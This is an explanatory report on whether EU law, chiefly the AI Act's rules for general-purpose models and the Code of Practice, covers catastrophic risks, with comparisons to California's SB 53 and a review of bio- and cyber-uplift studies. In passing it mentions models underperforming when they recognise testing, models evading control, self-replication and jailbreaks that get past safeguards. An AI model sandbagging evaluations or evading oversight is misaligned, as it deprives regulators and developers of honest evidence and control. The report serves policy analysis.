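# Large-scale risks from advanced general-purpose AI and whether EU law covers them

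## What does EU law regulate when it regulates general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI models are models that can competently do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry. The most capable of these models could contribute to harm on a very large scale. People could use them to carry out attacks, for instance with biological agents or against computer networks. A model could also act in ways its developers did not intend. Damage could also build up slowly, through many small changes that no one directs.

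The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence is the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, without the need for national laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Most of its more than 110 articles concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules on general-purpose models are in one short chapter, Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56). Other EU laws, on cybersecurity, online platforms and liability, may also apply, but Chapter V is the part of EU law that regulates the models themselves.

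### A product-safety law with a chapter added

The AI Act follows the pattern of the EU's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer must show that its product meets safety requirements before selling it, the CE mark on the product declares that it does, and national authorities can order unsafe products off the market. The Act uses the same vocabulary. Article 3 defines importers, distributors, conformity assessment, CE marking and product recall, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended text. Most duties begin with "placing on the market", the Act's central term, which means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time.

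Whether a product is safe depends on what it is for, so the Act sorts AI systems by their "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI that keeps critical infrastructure safe. Providers of these systems must meet requirements aimed at problems like bias, poor accuracy and unpredictable behaviour, and must complete a conformity assessment before release. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves almost all other AI systems unregulated.

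A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense, or has so many that listing them would not help classify it. One firm may use a model to screen CVs, which is a high-risk use, while another uses the same model to write birthday greetings, and its developer may know about neither. If the law regulated only uses, the duties would fall on the maker of the CV tool, who did not train the model and cannot retrain it. The problem is worse for large-scale harm, because some dangers come from what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through growing a pathogen, whatever its provider says it is for. The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also depends on an intended purpose, because it covers departures from one.

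The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, had no rules on general-purpose models. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes this in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* and points to the spread of generative AI to explain why they were added later. The dates in European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, are consistent with that explanation. The Council, where the national governments sit, settled its position on the draft on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that included Chapter V, which contains the rules on general-purpose models.

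*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, distinguishes the new Chapter V, which regulates models, from the rest of the Act, which regulates systems according to their risk. Legislators still kept the product-safety frame. Article 1 lists rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it lists only rules on placing them on the market. Chapter V therefore regulates a company's supply of a model. It covers how the model is developed and what other people do with it only through the duties of the company that supplies it.

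### Models, systems and who answers for them

An AI model is a component that becomes an AI system when someone combines it with other parts, such as a chat window or web search tools, so that people can use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. Legislators distinguished models from systems to provide legal certainty, as they explained in *Recital 97*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

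Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of products. The article sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, typically takes about that much, so the definition covers fairly small models. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

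A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. Suppose a start-up builds a recruitment tool on a large developer's model and sells the tool to a bank. The developer is the provider of the model and falls under Chapter V. The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system, and also a "downstream provider" under the Act because it builds on a model. The bank is the deployer. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so it has to follow the rules for systems and the rules for models.

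The AI Act defines deployers only for AI systems, not for models. Chapter V places its duties on model providers and on the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. A company does not become a model's provider simply by adapting someone else's model. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that this happens only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then the new provider has to document only its own changes. The Commission expects most adaptations to stay below that threshold.

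The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A model that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping is also not a general-purpose model under the Act until the company puts it on the market.

### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated version of 27 July 2026). The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. This documentation covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used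 for training. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters public does not have to keep the technical documentation or give that information to companies that build on the model.

Article 53 does not require providers to make their models less dangerous. A provider whose model writes working malware could still comply in full, as long as its documentation and copyright policy met the requirements.

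Safety enters with Article 55, which applies only to providers of models "with systemic risk". The term stands, roughly, for large-scale risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model presumptively belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models at large. Its provider has four further duties, and open-source providers have them too:

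- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
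- to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack, so that, among other things, no one can steal it.

The duty to assess and mitigate matters most for large-scale harm, and it is also the vaguest. Article 55 does not define an unacceptable level of risk, list measures that a provider must take, or require anyone's permission to release a model. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for this class or it becomes known that the model will meet it, but the provider may release the model without waiting for an answer. The maker of a high-risk CV tool must complete a conformity assessment before release, so the Act is, at least in form, stricter with the CV tool than with the model underneath it.

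### How binding the Code, the guidelines and the supervisors are

The documents that put these short provisions into practice differ a good deal in legal force. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, is responsible for getting such codes written and may invite providers and national authorities to take part. A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, while one that does not sign must show compliance by other means that the Commission judges adequate.

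Signing the Code of Practice gives a company limited legal protection. EU product law offers stronger protection through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. Codes of practice do not grant this presumption, as legislators made plain in recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. So a signatory could keep every promise in the Code and the Commission could still find that it breached Article 55. A company that breaks a promise in the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies. Providers may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

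Before July 2026, the Commission could have approved the Code under Article 56(6) through an implementing act, a binding Commission measure, which would have given it "general validity" across the EU. The amending regulation removed that power. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one is gone. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to set common rules itself, which would bind providers whether or not they had signed a code.

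The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them is in effect relying on winning in court.

Under Article 3, "AI Office" in the Act means the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. Its decisions bind them, subject to review by the Court of Justice, and it can fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, has none of these powers. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may qualify as having systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to act.

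### What applies when

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but no one could enforce them for the first year. Article 113, in the consolidated text reproduced on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page, delayed the provision on fines, and the Commission's powers of investigation also began only on 2 August 2026. During that first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Enforcement may begin gradually. The law firm WSGR reported on 3 August 2026 that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

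Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their leading models so quickly that this grace period probably covers few of the most capable ones.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released from that day on |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of models; transparency duties for AI systems |
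| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (originally 2 August 2027) |

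The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set the last two dates. It postponed the high-risk requirements because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It also added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Finally, it gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The same office therefore supervises both a developer's model and the chatbot that the developer builds on it. National authorities still supervise systems in certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

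The European Union's amending regulation changed only Article 56(6) of Chapter V, so the rules for determining which models carry systemic risk and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 remain as they were in 2024.

The postponement still matters for large-scale harm because the model rules will apply for a while without the high-risk requirements. Until December 2027, an AI system used as a safety component in a power grid does not have to meet those requirements, even though the provider of a general-purpose model inside it already has duties. If the system reaches the market before then, it remains exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. A system intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

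## What counts as a systemic risk?

Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" under Article 55, so the reach of that duty depends on what the term means. It comes from finance, where it stands for the danger that one failure, such as the collapse of a bank, sets off others until the whole system breaks down. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace that history and argue that the AI Act departs from it. Under Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, a systemic risk is one that:

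- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- has "a significant impact on the Union market";
- has that impact through the models' reach, or through harm that has occurred or is reasonably foreseeable, whether to safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights or society at large;
- "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

A model that helps someone release a pathogen could meet the Act's definition of systemic risk even if every hospital and power station kept working, because the definition does not require one failure to cause others, as in a banking crisis. The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording, as Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act shows.

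### What the elements mean

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It names no specific skill, such as designing a toxin or finding flaws in software, and sets no test score. The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer releases a better model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level in mind. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Carey (2025) calls the definition recursive because it measures advanced models against advanced models. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can stop counting as a systemic risk because competitors have overtaken it, even though its own capabilities have not changed.

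The requirement of market impact seems out of place in a rule about epidemics and cyberattacks. Hacker and colleagues suspect that it comes from the Act's roots in product-safety law and from its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the single market. On a narrow reading, only economic damage counts. They prefer a broader reading, which treats the Union market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights also counts as an impact on the market. They concede that the wording does not settle which reading is correct. The dispute hardly matters for mass-casualty attacks, since an epidemic or a week without electricity would disrupt trade and so meet the requirement on either reading. It matters more for harms like the gradual loss of privacy, whose economic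 cost is hard to show. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis and also deals with systemic risks, but it has no market requirement.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant", whether in deaths, euros or countries affected. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely disaster and a frequent, moderate harm can both qualify. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but "catastrophic" is not among them. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk, in the ordinary sense of mass death or ruinous damage, is a severe case of systemic risk and carries no extra duties.

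The value chain is the line of companies and products between a model's developer and its end users. Hacker and colleagues call the spread of risk along this chain, into services and applications that other firms build on the model, "vertical" and contrast it with the spread of content between users of a platform. The risk only has to be capable of spreading this way, so it can meet the definition even if few firms have built on the model yet.

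Legislators gave examples of systemic risks in a recital, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Recital 110* page. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists dangers that international work on AI had already identified, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". Legislators stated that the examples are not exhaustive. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so providers have to look elsewhere to find out what to test for.

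### The Code's four risks, and the procedure for others

For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice answers that question with a short list. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the damage they can do.
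- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

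A signatory may conclude that one of these risks is low for its model, but it cannot skip the analysis by claiming that the risk is not systemic.

For all other risks, Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out a procedure that starts with the signatory listing risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. The signatory bases this list on the five types of harm in Article 3(65) and a set of examples that includes damage to public mental health, privacy, the environment and economic security, as well as concentration of power. It must also consider what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

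The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code treats three characteristics, all taken from Article 3(65), as essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. Six others count in favour but are not required: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can materialise faster than anyone can respond, it can trigger other risks, its damage is hard to reverse, and a few people could cause disproportionate harm. The signatory uses these characteristics to decide which risks are systemic, and must then analyse those as well.

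Concentration of power could be a systemic risk, for instance if a small group used very capable models to seize control of a state. A provider could easily classify this as a risk to public security and to society as a whole. It would note that a few people could bring it about and that it would be hard to undo. The Code leaves the provider to judge whether the risk is "specific" to the most advanced models.

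The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also differ between the two groups. For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability and use them to decide. For a risk they have identified themselves, they may use other criteria if tiers are not suitable.

### Who decides that a new risk belongs on the list

In this scheme, a "novel" risk is any risk outside the four specified ones, even if it has existed for a long time. Discrimination, for example, has to go through the Code's procedure for unlisted risks.

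The provider first decides which risks go on its list of systemic risks. The AI Office can tell signatories about a danger, and they must then take the information into account, but Measure 2.1 gives the Office no power to add a risk to that list. Adding a fifth specified risk would require revising the Code. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to set up a process for such revisions, with regular reviews, such as every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

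The Commission can find a provider in breach for leaving out a systemic risk even if the provider follows the Code, because Article 55 covers systemic risks in general and following the Code does not guarantee compliance. A company that has not signed the Code does not have to use its list of four risks, but it must still address every systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65).

Writing while the Code was still in draft, Carey objects that this arrangement lets the companies that create the risks decide what the risks are. He expects them to favour dangers they can quantify and model, and cites as evidence a draft that moved risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". The final Code keeps much of that structure. Hacker and colleagues find almost no reference to fundamental rights among the four specified risks, except under harmful manipulation, and doubt that the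 indirect route through Measure 2.1 will bring such risks back in. The worry applies just as much to large-scale dangers that nobody has listed yet. Each risk a provider adds creates more work for it, and a provider that adds none faces consequences only if the Commission notices and disagrees.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to two hundred laboratories, and the model can guide a competent chemist through making a nerve agent. A risk can meet the definition through either the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health and safety, so the small number of users does not by itself take this risk outside it. The Code also treats reach as only a contributing characteristic. The phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain" is harder to apply, because a nerve agent spreads through the air and not through software products. A lawyer for the company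 could argue that the harm never travels along the value chain. That argument goes too far, because it would also exclude most biological and chemical attacks, which legislators named in recital 110 and the Code's drafters included in their list of four risks. The company would have a better defence if its model did only chemistry, because the European Commission would then regard it as too narrow to be a general-purpose model.

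The definition of systemic risk probably covers a disaster in a single country, such as one in which a model helps an attacker poison a city's water supply and all the victims live in Portugal. The definition's reference to the "Union market" could suggest that the harm has to cross a border. So could Article 55, where the duty covers systemic risks "at Union level", a phrase that the European Commission repeats in its own summary. But legislators made harm to people in several member states part of the definition of a "widespread infringement" in Article 3(61), and they put no such requirement in the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Recital 110 also mentions harm to one city. Moreover, the Act regulates risks, which exist before anyone is hurt. If the provider sells the model in all 27 member states, someone could use it against a water supply in any of them, even though each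 attack would hit only one place. A provider would have a stronger argument that a risk falls outside the definition if the danger were peculiar to one country, for example if its model were unusually good at manipulating voters in a language that only one small member state uses.

A systemic risk has to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, so the hardest case is a danger that weaker models also pose. Hacker and colleagues describe several ways to read "specific". If "risk" means a whole category, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, almost no risk is specific to the most advanced models, because older ones contribute to the same categories. If "specific" means only that the most advanced models have the capability, whether or not others have it too, even ordinary text generation qualifies, and so do the risks of false or discriminatory output. Hacker and colleagues would welcome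 that result but do not think the law supports it, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which makes little sense for skills that every model has.

They settle on a reading between these two. A risk is specific if its level, meaning probability combined with severity, is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. This fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2) and the statement in recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities. It also keeps the main catastrophic risks within the definition of systemic risk, as long as the best models give an attacker much more help than older ones do.

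A harm that all models cause to roughly the same degree does not count as a systemic risk, however serious it is. False statements by chatbots may be excluded for this reason, since better models tend to make fewer of them. However, Hacker and colleagues note that better models may also state their errors more convincingly. Sexualised deepfakes are another example, because image models far behind the frontier can produce them. The EU has since dealt with those through a separate ban.

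For catastrophic harm, the comparison could have a perverse effect over time. If freely downloadable models caught up with the leading ones in their ability to help design pathogens, the risk would become less "specific" to the newest models just as many more people gained the means to cause such harm. Signatories of the Code would still have to assess biological risk, because it is one of the four. But the Code uses a similar comparison for security. A signatory does not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for any one theft, since the thief could get the better model for free, but it offers no protection against the danger that the downloadable model itself creates.

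### Where the definition and the classification rule part ways

Article 51 picks out models by capability, though Article 3(65) might suggest that the Act would do so by the harm they could do. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a conceptual error because it merges the question of what a systemic risk is with the question of which companies should carry the duties in Article 55. Less advanced models can also do large-scale damage, and it is possible in principle that an advanced model would do none.

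To make the provisions fit together, they argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, because the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Their example of a model that might not is an advanced one with near-perfect guardrails. The Commission partly agrees, and its guidelines allow a provider to argue that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as the reason, because in its view such a model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep mitigating. The Commission's position is more persuasive, because users can sometimes remove guardrails, as recital 110 acknowledges, and a provider that escaped Article 55 because of its guardrails would no longer have a duty under that article to maintain them.

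There is also a mismatch in the other direction. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows that legislators wanted a model to be classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A very popular but technically unremarkable model could qualify on the second ground. Yet under Article 3(65) its risks would not be systemic, because they would not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Its provider would then have to mitigate systemic risks that, by definition, the model does not pose.

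Hacker and colleagues would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to cover. The Act would define systemic risk by the scale and nature of the harm, and no longer tie it to the most advanced models or to market impact. Legislators would then decide which models to cover as an open policy choice, using training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take a narrower view of the risks. They wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, and they wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Both groups accept that only some models need to carry the Article 55 duties, but they disagree about which risks the providers of those models should have to examine.

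### California's alternative: counting deaths and dollars

California, where several leading AI developers are based, regulates "catastrophic risk" under its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

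The two definitions give different results for some fairly ordinary scenarios:

| Foreseeable harm | Systemic risk under the AI Act? | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's expert help leads to a nerve-agent attack that kills 60 people | Yes, if the best models help significantly more than older ones | Yes |
| The same attack kills or seriously injures 30 people and damages little property | Possibly, as there is no minimum | No |
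| Criminals direct a model step by step through a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes, on the same condition as the first attack | Probably not, because people supervise the model |
| Thousands of separate frauds add up to $2 billion | Arguable | No, because there is no single incident |
| Many hiring tools discriminate because of the same model | Disputed | No |

California's SB 53 is clearer about the scale of harm lawmakers had in mind. It does not require the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, so a developer cannot dismiss a danger merely because weaker models pose it too. It also defines the risk separately from the companies it regulates, much as Hacker and colleagues recommend. The strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the summary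 *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

The numbers offer limited precision. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to one California Assembly committee analysis, and a later analysis puts it at 50. Neither figure follows from the technology. A developer also has to apply the threshold before anything has happened, and whether a chemical attack would kill 40 people or 60 may depend on the wind. "Material" is about as open to interpretation as "significant" in the EU's definition. The numbers and the single-incident rule do exclude gradual harm, however large the total. The AI Act could cover such harm, but a provider has to decide for itself when the damage is large enough to count.

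## Does EU law cover models that help people carry out biological or cyber attacks?

Two of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess involve a person using a model either to make a weapon or to break into computers. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it against what the same person could do with an ordinary search engine, since a model changes little if it only repeats a textbook that anyone can buy.

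The size of the uplift also matters legally. Hacker and colleagues argue that a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest. If they are right, a provider that has not signed the Code and whose tests show no uplift could claim that it has nothing to mitigate.

### Biology: on a screen and in a laboratory

The largest effects come from tests that people take at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices who could use the leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, though that comparison favors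 the novices a little because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with 57 participants.

Two other results are more worrying than the headline figure. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. And 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the developers' safeguards.

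*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from the laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Both groups had the internet, and one also had leading models without their safety filters. Neither group received training in the techniques. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

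The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

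Amazon tested a different skill, planning an attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, some with an unreleased model and some with a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. Uplift counted as "material" only if the model raised scores by at least a tenth of the scale, with statistical significance, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised an existing plan. This test is strict, because a model that helped people improve plans but not draft them would count as giving no material uplift. Only the radiological plans passed, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon trained the model against the radiological requests, updated its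 filters and retested it before wider release.

Participants in the first two studies used models that developers have since replaced several times, and there is little evidence on newer ones. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human experts in one biology evaluation. Anthropic treated this result as an early sign of the higher of its two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons, and as necessary but not sufficient for reaching that level. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and underperform, which makes low scores harder to trust.

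The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial compared how well a novice could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Beam and with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. It covered a single pathogen, and the result was not statistically significant. The choice of baseline matters more than the result, because if every developer compares its model with the previous release, each can find that its own model adds little help while the total help available keeps rising.

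Most trials also recruit novices, who may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI help, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, a decision Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the company's own uplift trials. The report adds that it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining and handling materials, still hold attackers back.

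### Cyberattacks

The gap between knowing how to carry out an attack and doing it is smaller in cybersecurity, because the whole attack can take place on computers. In Anthropic's own tests, its Claude Mythos Preview model took full control of ten fully patched programs, while two earlier Claude models each achieved only a single crash, a less serious result. Anthropic withheld details of about 99 percent of the flaws it had found because they were still unfixed, so outsiders could not check most of the findings at the time.

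The same model can find mathematical weaknesses that specialists have missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack halved HAWK's key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. The model also made an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. Anthropic points out that neither discovery lets anyone break into a working system.

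The PHP flaws of October 2026 came closer to causing real damage. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, found two critical flaws. News of the flaws leaked early, TechTarget later reported, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but no one had reported mass exploitation. AI helped the defenders first in this case, but their advantage lasted only as long as it took to distribute the fixes.

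Criminals use these models too. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one person had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and extort them. The evidence that models help attackers is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological ones. But the worst biological attack would be much worse, because an epidemic can't be undone the way a hospital can restore its files from a backup.

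### What the provider of the model must do

The general duty in Article 55 covers both risks without naming either, and the Code's safety chapter sets out steps for signatories to meet it. When a signatory evaluates a model, it must draw out the model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker could. Testers who stop as soon as the model refuses a request learn little about its abilities.

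The Code lists human uplift trials among the possible methods, alongside written benchmarks and adversarial testing, and lets the signatory choose. The choice of method can decide the outcome. A company that tested the models of mid-2025 the way Zhang and colleagues did would have found that they helped novices a great deal, while one that ran a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues would have found no significant effect. Both methods are respectable, but the company has an obvious interest in choosing the laboratory trial.

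A signatory must then reduce the risks it finds. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering. The 89.6 percent figure suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 did not hold up well, at least for the kind of questions Zhang and colleagues asked.

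Filters and vetting also depend on the model running on computers that the provider controls. Once people have downloaded a model, its provider can no longer see what they do with it or take it back, so the decision to release it is the last effective control. Someone who then removes its refusals will usually have no duties under Chapter V, because this takes far less computing power than the Commission requires to treat them as a provider. Specialised biology models may be too narrow for Article 55 to apply.

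The value of these duties depends on whether anyone checks compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the latest models, above all Mythos, now have dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and that the most demanding duties rely on providers' declarations about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

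### What other EU law adds on cyberattacks

Outside the AI Act, EU law on cyberattacks binds the attacker, the organisation under attack and the maker of the vulnerable software.

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish illegal access to computer systems and interference with systems or data, as well as attempts and assistance, whether or not the attacker used AI. If an attack causes serious damage or hits critical infrastructure, the maximum sentence must be at least five years in prison. The directive also makes it a crime to supply hacking tools, but only if the program was designed or adapted primarily for such attacks and the supplier intends it for that use. This probably covers someone who retrains a downloaded model to write malware and sells it to criminals, but not the provider of a general-purpose model, who normally meets neither condition.

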